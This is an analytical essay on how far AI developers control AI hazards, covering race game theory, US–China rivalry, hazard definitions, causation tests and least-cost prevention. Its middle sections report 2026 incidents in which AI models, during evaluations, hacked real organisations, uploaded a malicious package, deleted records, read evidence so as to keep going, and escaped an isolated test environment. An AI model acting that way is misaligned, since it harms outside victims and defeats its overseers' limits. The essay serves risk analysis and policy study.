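A does better by being hasty whether B is careful (72 points against 50) or hasty (40 against 10). B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 40 points each, although each would get 50 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios also uses for the position of today's AI companies.

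The chance of a disaster is 20% when both are hasty. If A alone becomes careful, it loses three quarters of its expected points, and the chance of a disaster falls only to 18%, because B is still hasty and now wins nine times out of ten.

A penalty would change the result. If a government fined every hasty developer the equivalent of 35 points, haste would be worth 37 points against a careful rival and 5 against a hasty one. Care would be worth 50 and 10, so both developers would choose care. A government can impose such a penalty on companies in its own territory, but no higher authority can impose one on the United States and China.

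Less hostility would help too. Suppose each side thinks the other's success is worth 60 points to it instead of 0, perhaps because both expect to share in the benefits. If both are careful, each gets 80, and a side that cheats by being hasty gets only 78. But if the other side is hasty, a side gets 53 by being careful and 64 by being hasty. So each side wants to be careful as long as it can be sure the other is too. Inspections could be enough to keep both careful, without fines.

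### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known general version of this argument. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum of *µ*, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

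Another number, enmity (*e*), describes how much the teams mind losing to one another. At 0, they don't care who wins, and at 1, they mind a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times *e*. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when:

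**safety = µ / (e × n)**

Safety can't exceed 1. With *µ* = 2 and five fully hostile teams, safety is 2 / (1 × 5) = 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. With two teams, safety is 1 and there is no disaster. A larger *µ* makes the race safer, because a team gains less from neglecting safety when ability matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, the chance of a disaster is:

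| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity reduce the danger. Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about their own or their rivals' abilities. A team that knows it is weak will take safety risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took such risks.

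This result complicates the case for more openness between AI companies. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before could make a rival hurry. But inspections can build the trust that an agreement needs. Ideally, inspectors would tell each side how careful the other is without revealing how capable it is.

The model is highly simplified, with one winner, one choice of safety level per team, and no government intervention. In it, more safety always means less speed, whereas Amodei argues that safe practices also attract employees and customers, which would give companies a reason to copy them. The disaster in the model is an AI accident, not a war. Rivalry between states is represented by enmity, so it can make a loss of control more likely even if the states never fight. Chin's flowchart leads only to war, so it omits this path.

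### Can one developer slow the race?

Chin says the useful measures against this risk have more to do with relations between countries than with AI development. Yet the flowchart starts with an AI race, and developers are the ones racing. In 2026, many of them said they wanted to slow down but couldn't do it alone.

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in late July. Its signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories wanted the American government to support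 an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
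2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of checking that everyone complies.

According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks replied that the companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. That is true of any single company. In the payoff table, A can always choose to be careful, but by doing so it loses most of its expected points and barely reduces the danger. A joint slowdown is harder, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.

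Sacks has a stronger case against whoever is in front. When all the teams in the race model know one another's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is far ahead can be careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the companies should police themselves.

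On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace progress in general. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay part of the training of its own next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14. Anthropic's 14-day commitment shows that a leading company can take some action alone, and the difference between the two waits suggests how much more it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

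*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. OpenAI has its own plan, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses alongside Amodei's. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Two leading rivals that both ask for common limits are in a better position than A and B in the table, since each has told the other what it would prefer. They still have no agreement, and a voluntary one would leave each free to cheat. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, and covers internal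 controls, audits and board oversight.

This hazard is therefore only partly outside developers' control. Each developer adds to the race with every model it releases, but none can end the race by stopping. Each can, on its own, make an agreement easier by letting inspectors in and telling governments what rules it could accept.

### Is the race necessary, or overstated?

Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then get ahead. Many American officials and companies share that fear. If a hostile government would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries, some risk of an accident may be worth accepting to stay ahead. In the race model, people who hold this view put enmity close to 1. Someone who thinks life would be much the same if China led would put it far lower and accept less risk. People may therefore disagree about whether to race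 even if they agree on every technical fact.

Others think that talk of a race between nations hides ordinary competition between companies. Karpf describes a handful of companies competing for customers and investors, and insists that regulation can change what the market rewards. Much of the pressure on Anthropic comes from OpenAI and Google, which are subject to the same American laws. The United States could make all three wait 60 days without China's consent. It would lose its lead only if that lead were shorter than the delay, or if companies kept adding further delays. The domestic race therefore looks easier to slow than the international one.

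Export controls are the main tool for people who want to stay ahead. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking agreements on safety. The race model shows why these two aims can conflict. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If chip controls double the lead to 0.4 but anger the rival enough to double enmity to 1, safety is still 0.4. The controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

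It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. China had proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's report on that draft describes fairly mild rules, which exempt technology that is already public and don't cover foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or an app. Asia Times (2026) reports that before an earlier meeting, Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted to discuss AI only because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. A safety agreement becomes harder to reach when each side sees the other's offer to talk as a sign of weakness.

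The two governments have nevertheless started to build barriers. After the May summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. By September, the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) included a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and BigGo Finance adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it.

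An incident channel acts late in the causal path. It can keep a rogue AI agent's attack on a Chinese bank from being mistaken for an act of war, but it doesn't slow the race. Nothing on Xinhua's list limits what either country may build. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

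### Is this another Cold War?

Chin draws a comparison with the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades over whose political and economic system would prevail. They never fought each other directly, but their rivalry made wars that had local causes, in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan, larger and bloodier. This supports Chin's idea of a second-order effect, in which a rivalry can make a conflict much worse without having started it.

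The Cold War also shows that an arms race can be based on a mistaken belief about a rival's strength. In the late 1950s, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but many American politicians believed it was far behind. Today's governments could misjudge a rival's AI just as badly, because it is hard to tell from a model's test scores what an army can do with it.

Nuclear arms control was easier than controlling AI in some ways. Governments owned the missiles and could count each other's silos by satellite. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, and a model is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Satellites can spot large data centres but can't show whether the computers inside are designing weapons or processing insurance claims. Nuclear warheads also had no civilian use, so a country lost no income by giving some up, whereas a country that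 gives up AI also gives up medicines and economic growth.

In other ways the present looks more hopeful than the Cold War did. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, while BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed about $60 billion in tariff reductions at their third summit of the year. Washington and Beijing have also agreed on a channel for AI incidents before any crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought Washington and Moscow close to nuclear war before they set up their hotline in 1963.

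The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but this is limited evidence that great powers can manage an arms race. It is a single case, and in 1983 avoiding nuclear war depended heavily on one Soviet officer, who doubted a computer warning of an American missile attack.

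## How can you tell whether a hazard is outside a developer's control?

You cannot tell whether a developer controls a hazard just from whether the hazard is an ability of AI. A developer can cut the pollution from its own data centres, which is not an ability of AI, but can do very little about AI's ability to replace office workers. Control is hard to judge partly because analysts have some choice about which link of a causal path to call the hazard, and a different choice can make a different party look responsible.

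### Two definitions of a hazard

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which could describe almost any early step in the causal path. Chin prefers to call the model's abilities the hazard, partly because developers already test for them, but finds the choice less straightforward in cases of rivalry between states. A model's abilities can do good as well as harm, but nobody benefits from a tense relationship between states.

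STPA, the method that describes a control room in terms of commands and feedback, defines a hazard more narrowly. Its handbook, as quoted by Mylius, says a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. Mylius applies this to an AI company whose researchers use an agent they don't fully trust. The system is the company, including its staff, its monitoring programs and the agent, while the internet is outside. One loss would be losing the company's trade secrets, and one hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. The corresponding rule is that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders, and someone inside the company has to enforce it.

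Here is a ransomware attack on a hospital, drawn both ways:

| | Chin's approach | STPA, with the hospital as the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that is good at attacking computers | The only patient records are on computers that outsiders can reach |
| What releases it | A gang uses the model to lock the records | A gang attacks, with or without a model |
| Harm | Patients go without treatment | Patients go without treatment |
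| Rule that follows | The model must not help with attacks | The hospital must keep a copy that outsiders can't reach |
| Who seems responsible | The model developer | The hospital |

Whether a hazard seems to be outside a developer's control depends even more on where the analyst draws the system's boundary than on how "hazard" is defined. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the boundary encloses only what the people in the study can control, so an analyst who works for a hospital will find hazards that hospitals can fix. This is useful to the hospital, but it can't show how much of the danger a developer controls. An analyst could also study the same attack with the developer as the system. The hazard might then be that the model helps strangers write malware, which would make the developer look responsible.

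### Three tests

It helps to stop asking who owns the hazard and to ask what would change if a particular developer acted differently:

- **The but-for test:** would the harm have happened anyway, without what the developer did?
- **The removal test:** could the developer, acting alone, remove the hazard or greatly reduce it?
- **The replacement test:** if it did, would another developer's model fill the gap?

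A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. Most harms have several, because several things had to coincide. A forest fire, for example, may need a spark, dry grass and a strong wind. These causes are jointly sufficient, meaning that together they are enough to start the fire, though none is enough alone. Each minimal cut set for the blackout was a group of this kind. If only one such group is present, every member of it is a but-for cause. The model's error and the short-staffed control room would then both count as but-for causes, and the test would not rank them.

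The but-for test fails when another cause would have produced the same harm anyway. Suppose two campers each light a fire, and both fires spread to the same cabin. Either fire would have burned it down, so neither camper is a but-for cause, yet the cabin would still be standing if both had been careful. Developers with equally capable models are in the same position. The replacement test shows that a gang that uses one of the models could have used another.

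For something as common as ransomware, each answer is an amount of harm. In the earlier invented example, AI raised the yearly harm from $25 million to $62 million, so about 60% of the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose that all the gangs use one developer's model, and the developer shuts them out. They switch to a slightly weaker rival, which gives them a 58% chance of success at each of the five steps instead of 60%. The harm falls to about $52 million, so shutting the gangs out prevents about $10 million of the $37 million in harm that AI added.

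The answers also change with time. If rivals are six months behind, a developer that withholds a dangerous skill gives hospitals about six months to repair their software. A criminal banned by one company can open an account with another unless that company knows what to look for, so developers can also make replacement harder by warning one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared it with the authorities and other companies.

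### The tests applied to the six cases

| Case | Would the harm have happened without the developer's act? | Could the developer remove the hazard alone? | Would a rival's model fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Probably, if the attacker is a trained specialist; perhaps not, if a novice | Largely, for its own model, at some cost to honest research | In part, and more so as downloadable models improve |
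| Cyberattack | Often, because gangs attacked before AI, but less often with success | In part, for its own model, but not the victims' old software | Usually |
| Sudden loss of control | No, if its own system starts the catastrophe | Yes, for its own system, by not building or not running it | Perhaps later, if a rival builds a similar system |
| Gradual loss of control | Yes | No, because the hazard is the skill that customers pay for | Yes |
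| Energy use | Climate change, yes; its own emissions, no | Largely, for its own data centres, but not the grid's fuel | Yes, if customers move to a rival |
| Rivalry between states | Probably | No, though it can refuse to supply an army | Yes, if the army finds another supplier |

A developer's control is clearest in a sudden loss of control, where its own system would have to start the catastrophe. Its control is weak in a gradual loss of control, even though the hazard there is also an AI ability. This helps explain how Chin can name mostly abilities as hazards and still conclude that many of the risks lie outside developers' control.

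The answers in the table are for a single developer, and they can change when all developers are considered together. If no developer offered a model with hacking skills, the gangs would be no more capable than they were before AI, so the industry as a whole controls whether they get this help, even though no single developer does. An agreement or a law could therefore help. But even all developers together could not repair a hospital's old software, replace China's coal plants or settle the dispute over Taiwan.

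### Models that broke into real companies

Several events of 2026 show how the tests apply to a real causal path. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during evaluations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In each evaluation, the model had to find secret information on a target computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Another company had built all four evaluations, and the models ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its products.

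The most concerning case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

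Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

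The open internet connection and the reckless model were together enough to cause the harm, and removing either would have prevented it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Most of the damage would also have been prevented if the model had stopped at the first good sign that it was dealing with a real company.

Two other incidents suggest that fixing only one of these causes would be unwise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions even though there was no faulty connection. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

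This hazard was well within Anthropic's control by the removal test. The company could have checked the connection, trained the model differently or left some filters on. It estimates that the filters it uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The replacement test hardly matters here, because no rival would have run Anthropic's tests if Anthropic had cancelled them.

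Some outsiders put more weight on the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents "a problem in the evaluation supply chain", and cites the site's earlier report of three breaches at three AI companies that shared a supplier. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reports that security experts drew a similar lesson. A shared supplier may explain why several companies had incidents at about the same time, which the behaviour of one company's model can't explain. But each developer chose its supplier and could have inspected the tests, so the supplier's involvement doesn't put the hazard outside the developers' control. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which is welcome because nearly all the evidence so far comes from Anthropic.

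### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, then a tampered tool for software developers, then an AI tool belonging to Binance. According to *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026), the hackers had spent months compromising engineers' computers, then used the AI tool to reach the systems that hold customers' money. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours.

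It is hard to say whether the AI tool was a but-for cause. The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI blamed North Korea. State hackers who have controlled engineers' computers for months might have gotten to the money without the tool, which may only have saved them time.

The removal test is easier to apply. The model's developer might have made the model harder to hijack, but Binance decided to connect the AI tool to its systems. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance responded by rebuilding systems and cancelling the affected engineers' credentials, and no model developer could have done either. Replacing the model with a rival's would probably have made little difference, since the hackers needed the tool's access more than its intelligence. This hazard was therefore mostly external to the model's developer, although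 AI was part of the causal path.

Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new thing about the theft was that the victim, rather than the attacker, had AI. A benchmark of hacking skill would not have predicted the theft, because the danger came from what the victim's AI tool could access.

### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the aviation regulator also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that month that the outages drew attention to AI, but that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

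All three tests require a causal path, and harmful events can cluster by chance without one. Suppose a country has 40 large outages a year, at random times. The chance that five or more fall in the same week is about 6% in any one year and close to 50% over a decade. People notice such a week and forget the many weeks without outages.

The outage at the National Security Agency may be indirectly connected to AI. Organisations have been hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and a hasty repair can break something. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the outage. If that is right, a model's skill at finding flaws was probably a but-for cause of the outage that day. But the flaws existed before any model found them, and if defenders had not known about them, attackers might have found them first. If the developer had removed this skill from its model, it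 would have prevented this outage but might have allowed a worse one.

### What the incident records show

A few vivid events can mislead, so it is worth looking at larger collections. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, gathers news reports of harm and near misses that involve AI. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used it to study how harm comes about. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. A close study of more than 200 incidents produced six mechanisms, which Hoffmann then checked against a random sample of 200:

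| Mechanism | Example | Who sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | The developer and the user |
| Misuse | Criminals get a chatbot to write malware | The user |
| Attack on an AI system | Somebody tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards | The attacker |
| AI failure | A faulty program in Arkansas cuts the home care of disabled people | Nobody on purpose |
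| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers trust a program that wrongly accuses people of cheating in a language test | The reviewers and their employer |
| Integration harm | A program gives café staff constantly changing shifts | The company that installs it |

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases there was too little information to tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

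The language test shows that a better model may matter little when people fail to check its results. The British government required some immigrants to pass the test, and the testing company used voice recognition to catch people who took it for others. The program flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a rate so high that anyone should have realized something was wrong. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

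Starbucks used a shift-planning program to match staff to the expected number of customers. The program worked as its makers intended, but employees could no longer plan their weeks or count on a steady income. A more accurate forecast of customers would not have helped them.

Hoffmann concludes that harm has so far been only weakly connected to how capable a model is. Hoffmann bases this on a series of cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did damage, but did not calculate a correlation. Most of the cases also date from before capable agents were common. They are a good reason to monitor simple systems, but they provide little evidence about how dangerous the most capable ones are.

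The database also leaves out the hazards that are furthest from developers. Hoffmann suspects that it contains too few integration harms because it depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. An incident counts only if an AI system's behaviour led directly to the harm, which would exclude fumes from a data centre's turbines or a war that began with an arms race. Hoffmann notes that the effects of AI's energy use seldom appear as separate incidents. The database is therefore not evidence that such hazards are rare.

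### What developers write about, and what goes wrong

If developers mainly think about the hazards they control, their documents should show it. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had not filled in the template. They used a language model to extract the risks from the remaining sections and sort them into categories. They then compared these risks with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

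Developers wrote mostly about bias and offensive content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and about technical failures (37%). These also account for about half of the recorded incidents, at 27% and 24%. The other categories match less well:

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
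| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use makes up a far larger share of the incidents than of the developers' warnings, and the largest part of it is fraud, scams and manipulation of particular people. This fits the idea that developers write about what they can test. A developer can measure whether a model misreads long texts, but can't easily foresee who will use it for fraud.

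Few of the incidents involve social and environmental harm, but Rao and colleagues point out that such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so newspapers report them less. The low figure therefore doesn't show that researchers worry too much about these harms. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' attention as foresight, which is plausible, but reports would also be scarce if the harms never arrived, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

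Of the sections on risk, 96% were exact copies of others, and the percentages in the developers' column include the copies, so a few popular texts count many times. The model cards also date from July 2024 and come from anyone who uploads a model, whereas the largest developers now publish long system cards with tests of a model's biological and hacking skills. The study describes what a typical uploader writes, which may be quite different from what Anthropic or OpenAI worries about.

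### Whom do experts hold responsible?

Saeri and colleagues also asked the 272 experts in their Delphi survey to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven groups are for each of the 24 risks and how vulnerable they are to it. Developers of general-purpose models got a median of 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and governments and other rule-makers did on most. Members of the public whom AI affects got 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but mostly 2 or 3 for responsibility.

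These ratings need not conflict with the view that developers can't control many of the hazards. Each rating combined a group's ability to act with its duty to act and its part in causing the harm, so a developer could get a 5 because the experts think it ought to act, even if it could not remove the hazard alone. The ratings therefore show whom experts want to act, but they can't be used for the removal test. Chin took part in the survey and is one of its many authors, which also suggests that the two views are compatible.

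MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, compares AI to aviation in the gap between who is responsible for preventing harm and who is vulnerable to it. Passengers suffer from a crash, but engineers and regulators have to prevent it. Aviation has binding standards and liability to make up for this gap, while AI has few such measures. The summary adds that limiting the models alone may not solve problems caused by competition between companies or countries.

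The experts also estimated how much "pragmatic" efforts by organisations and governments would reduce the risk. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years from competitive races, between developers or between states, at 16.6% if everybody carried on as before and 7% with such efforts. For AI's dangerous capabilities, the chance fell from 21.5% to 12%. The experts seem to think that policy can reduce the risk from races, which no single developer can stop, at least as much as the risk from a model's own abilities. The survey did not specify the efforts, so part of the fall may only reflect what each expert imagined.

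The figure for environmental harm was still 12% with pragmatic efforts, which looks high given that data centres produce half a percent of energy-related emissions. This may be because the survey counted any damage above $100 billion as a catastrophe. At $100 of damage per tonne of CO₂, as in the earlier example, five years of data-centre emissions would do roughly $120 billion of damage. Some experts may have counted this kind of slow damage, while others may have thought only of sudden disasters.

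### Excuses and blind spots

Calling a hazard external can give a developer an excuse. When Anthropic called the break-ins closer to operational failures, attention shifted from the models to the faulty set-up, until a longer investigation shifted it back. This can happen without bad faith. Anthropic had too readily believed what its models wrote about themselves.

The replacement test is even easier to abuse. Suppose five developers sell models that are equally good at writing malware. Each can truthfully say that if it added strict filters, gangs would switch to a rival. If all five accept that as a reason to do nothing, the gangs get their malware, even though the five could make a large difference by acting together. A developer that applied the test honestly would therefore ask for a rule that applies to all five.

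Calling a hazard internal creates a different problem, because people then look for the solution inside the model. Hoffmann points out that a filter strict enough to stop a model from writing fraudulent emails will probably also block many honest ones, because the two look alike. A government that relied on such filters might neglect the hospital's backups, the reviewers who trust a broken program, and the company that gives an AI tool access to its customers' money. It could also believe that a model with good test results is safe wherever anyone installs it.

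A one-word label always risks one of these mistakes, so it is better to state how much harm each party can prevent. In the ransomware example, one developer can prevent about $10 million of harm a year by shutting out the gangs, while the targets can prevent $31 million by halving the chance that a single step of the attack succeeds.

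## Who is best placed to prevent the harm, and what is required of them?

In the ransomware example, the targets can prevent three times as much harm as one developer, but that doesn't settle who should act, because their defences might cost more than they save. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The duty to prevent a harm should therefore usually fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, whom economists call the least-cost avoider.

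### The cheapest barrier depends on the path

Here is an invented example with two paths to harm. In the first, a chatbot gives novices dangerous biological advice, and the expected harm is $60 million a year. The developer could prevent three quarters of this harm with filters that cost $5 million, including the value of the legitimate research they block. Health services could prevent half of it by spending $40 million on preparing for outbreaks.

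The second path is the ransomware from earlier, which causes $62 million of harm. The developer's filters cost $8 million and reduce the harm only to $52 million, because the gangs switch to a slightly weaker rival model. The targets can halve the harm for $6 million by patching their software faster.

Each entry adds the cost of prevention to the harm that remains:

| Who acts | Biological advice | Ransomware |
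|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $60 million | $62 million |
| Developer only | 5 + 15 = **$20 million** | 8 + 52 = $60 million |
| Defenders only | 40 + 30 = $70 million | 6 + 31 = **$37 million** |
| Both | 45 + 7.5 = $52.5 million | 14 + 26 = $40 million |

The developer is the least-cost avoider on the first path, and the targets are the least-cost avoiders on the second. If nobody else acts, the filters against ransomware are still worth having, because they prevent $10 million of harm at a cost of $8 million. Once the targets have halved the harm, the filters prevent only about $5 million of harm, which is less than they cost.

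The answer also depends on which benefits the analyst counts, because preparing for outbreaks helps against natural diseases too. If natural diseases cost another $80 million a year and preparation halves that cost as well, the cheapest option is for both to act, at a total of $92.5 million, compared with $100 million if only the developer acts.

A legal duty matters most when the least-cost avoider isn't the one who gets hurt. A company that loses money to ransomware already has a reason to repair its software, whereas a developer loses little when a gang misuses its model. Making the developer pay for the damage afterwards would give it a reason to prevent misuse, but no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so for the worst harms the duty has to apply before the harm occurs.

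It can also be hard to identify the least-cost avoider. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked instead who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. With AI, the knowledge needed to make that comparison is scattered. For example, a developer can see what people ask its model, but only a hospital knows which of its machines still run ten-year-old software.

### Is acting upstream necessary?

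Chin accepts that the least-cost principle points upstream, towards the model, but calls an upstream focus "a necessary but insufficient condition for good risk management". Chin wants measures at three levels:

- **The model:** how the developer collects data, trains the model and releases it.
- **The application:** how a particular product or organisation uses the model.
- **Society:** laws, public services and politics.

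For the power grid, the safeguards could be to test the model on simulated emergencies, have an engineer approve each command, and open cooled public halls to people without power.

The earlier cases support the claim that action by the developer is "insufficient". Even with a perfect model, two of the four minimal cut sets for the blackout would have remained. The claim that such action is "necessary" is harder to defend for every path. In Chin's discussion, most of the measures against a gradual loss of control are downstream, and most of those for preventing war are diplomatic. In the ransomware table, the cheapest choice requires no action by the developer. But that result assumes that the targets repair their software on time, and a developer can't count on thousands of small companies to do that.

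### The case for acting at the model

By changing a model, a developer can block a dangerous request for every customer on the same day, while each hospital has to find the money and staff for its own repairs. Amodei argues that whether somebody can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

Developers also have the money and the specialists. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, sets out the arguments for the model-centred approach, though it disagrees with much of it. Some scholars consider the approach the only realistic one because governments have far less expertise than developers. Others point out that certain outputs are harmful in themselves, so it is efficient to stop them at the model.

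Severity is another reason to act before harm occurs. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash. Improving defences after each attack also works well against ransomware, but it is a poor way to protect against an engineered pandemic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from mistakes.

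But because criminals can switch models, the safeguards that matter most are those on the weakest-guarded model that is good enough for the job.

### The case for acting further down the path

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay takes what it calls a sociotechnical view, arguing that harm comes from the way technology, organisations and people interact. One of its examples is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005 when the levees broke. The authorities responded with a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but better levees don't fix the run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure that contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

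The essay recommends starting from the harm, as a fault tree does, rather than starting from a model's ability and working out what harm might follow, because analysts who begin with the model tend to propose measures aimed at the model. It also questions whether companies can judge their own risks well, because they lack independence and their routines can filter out the information about danger that a regulator needs.

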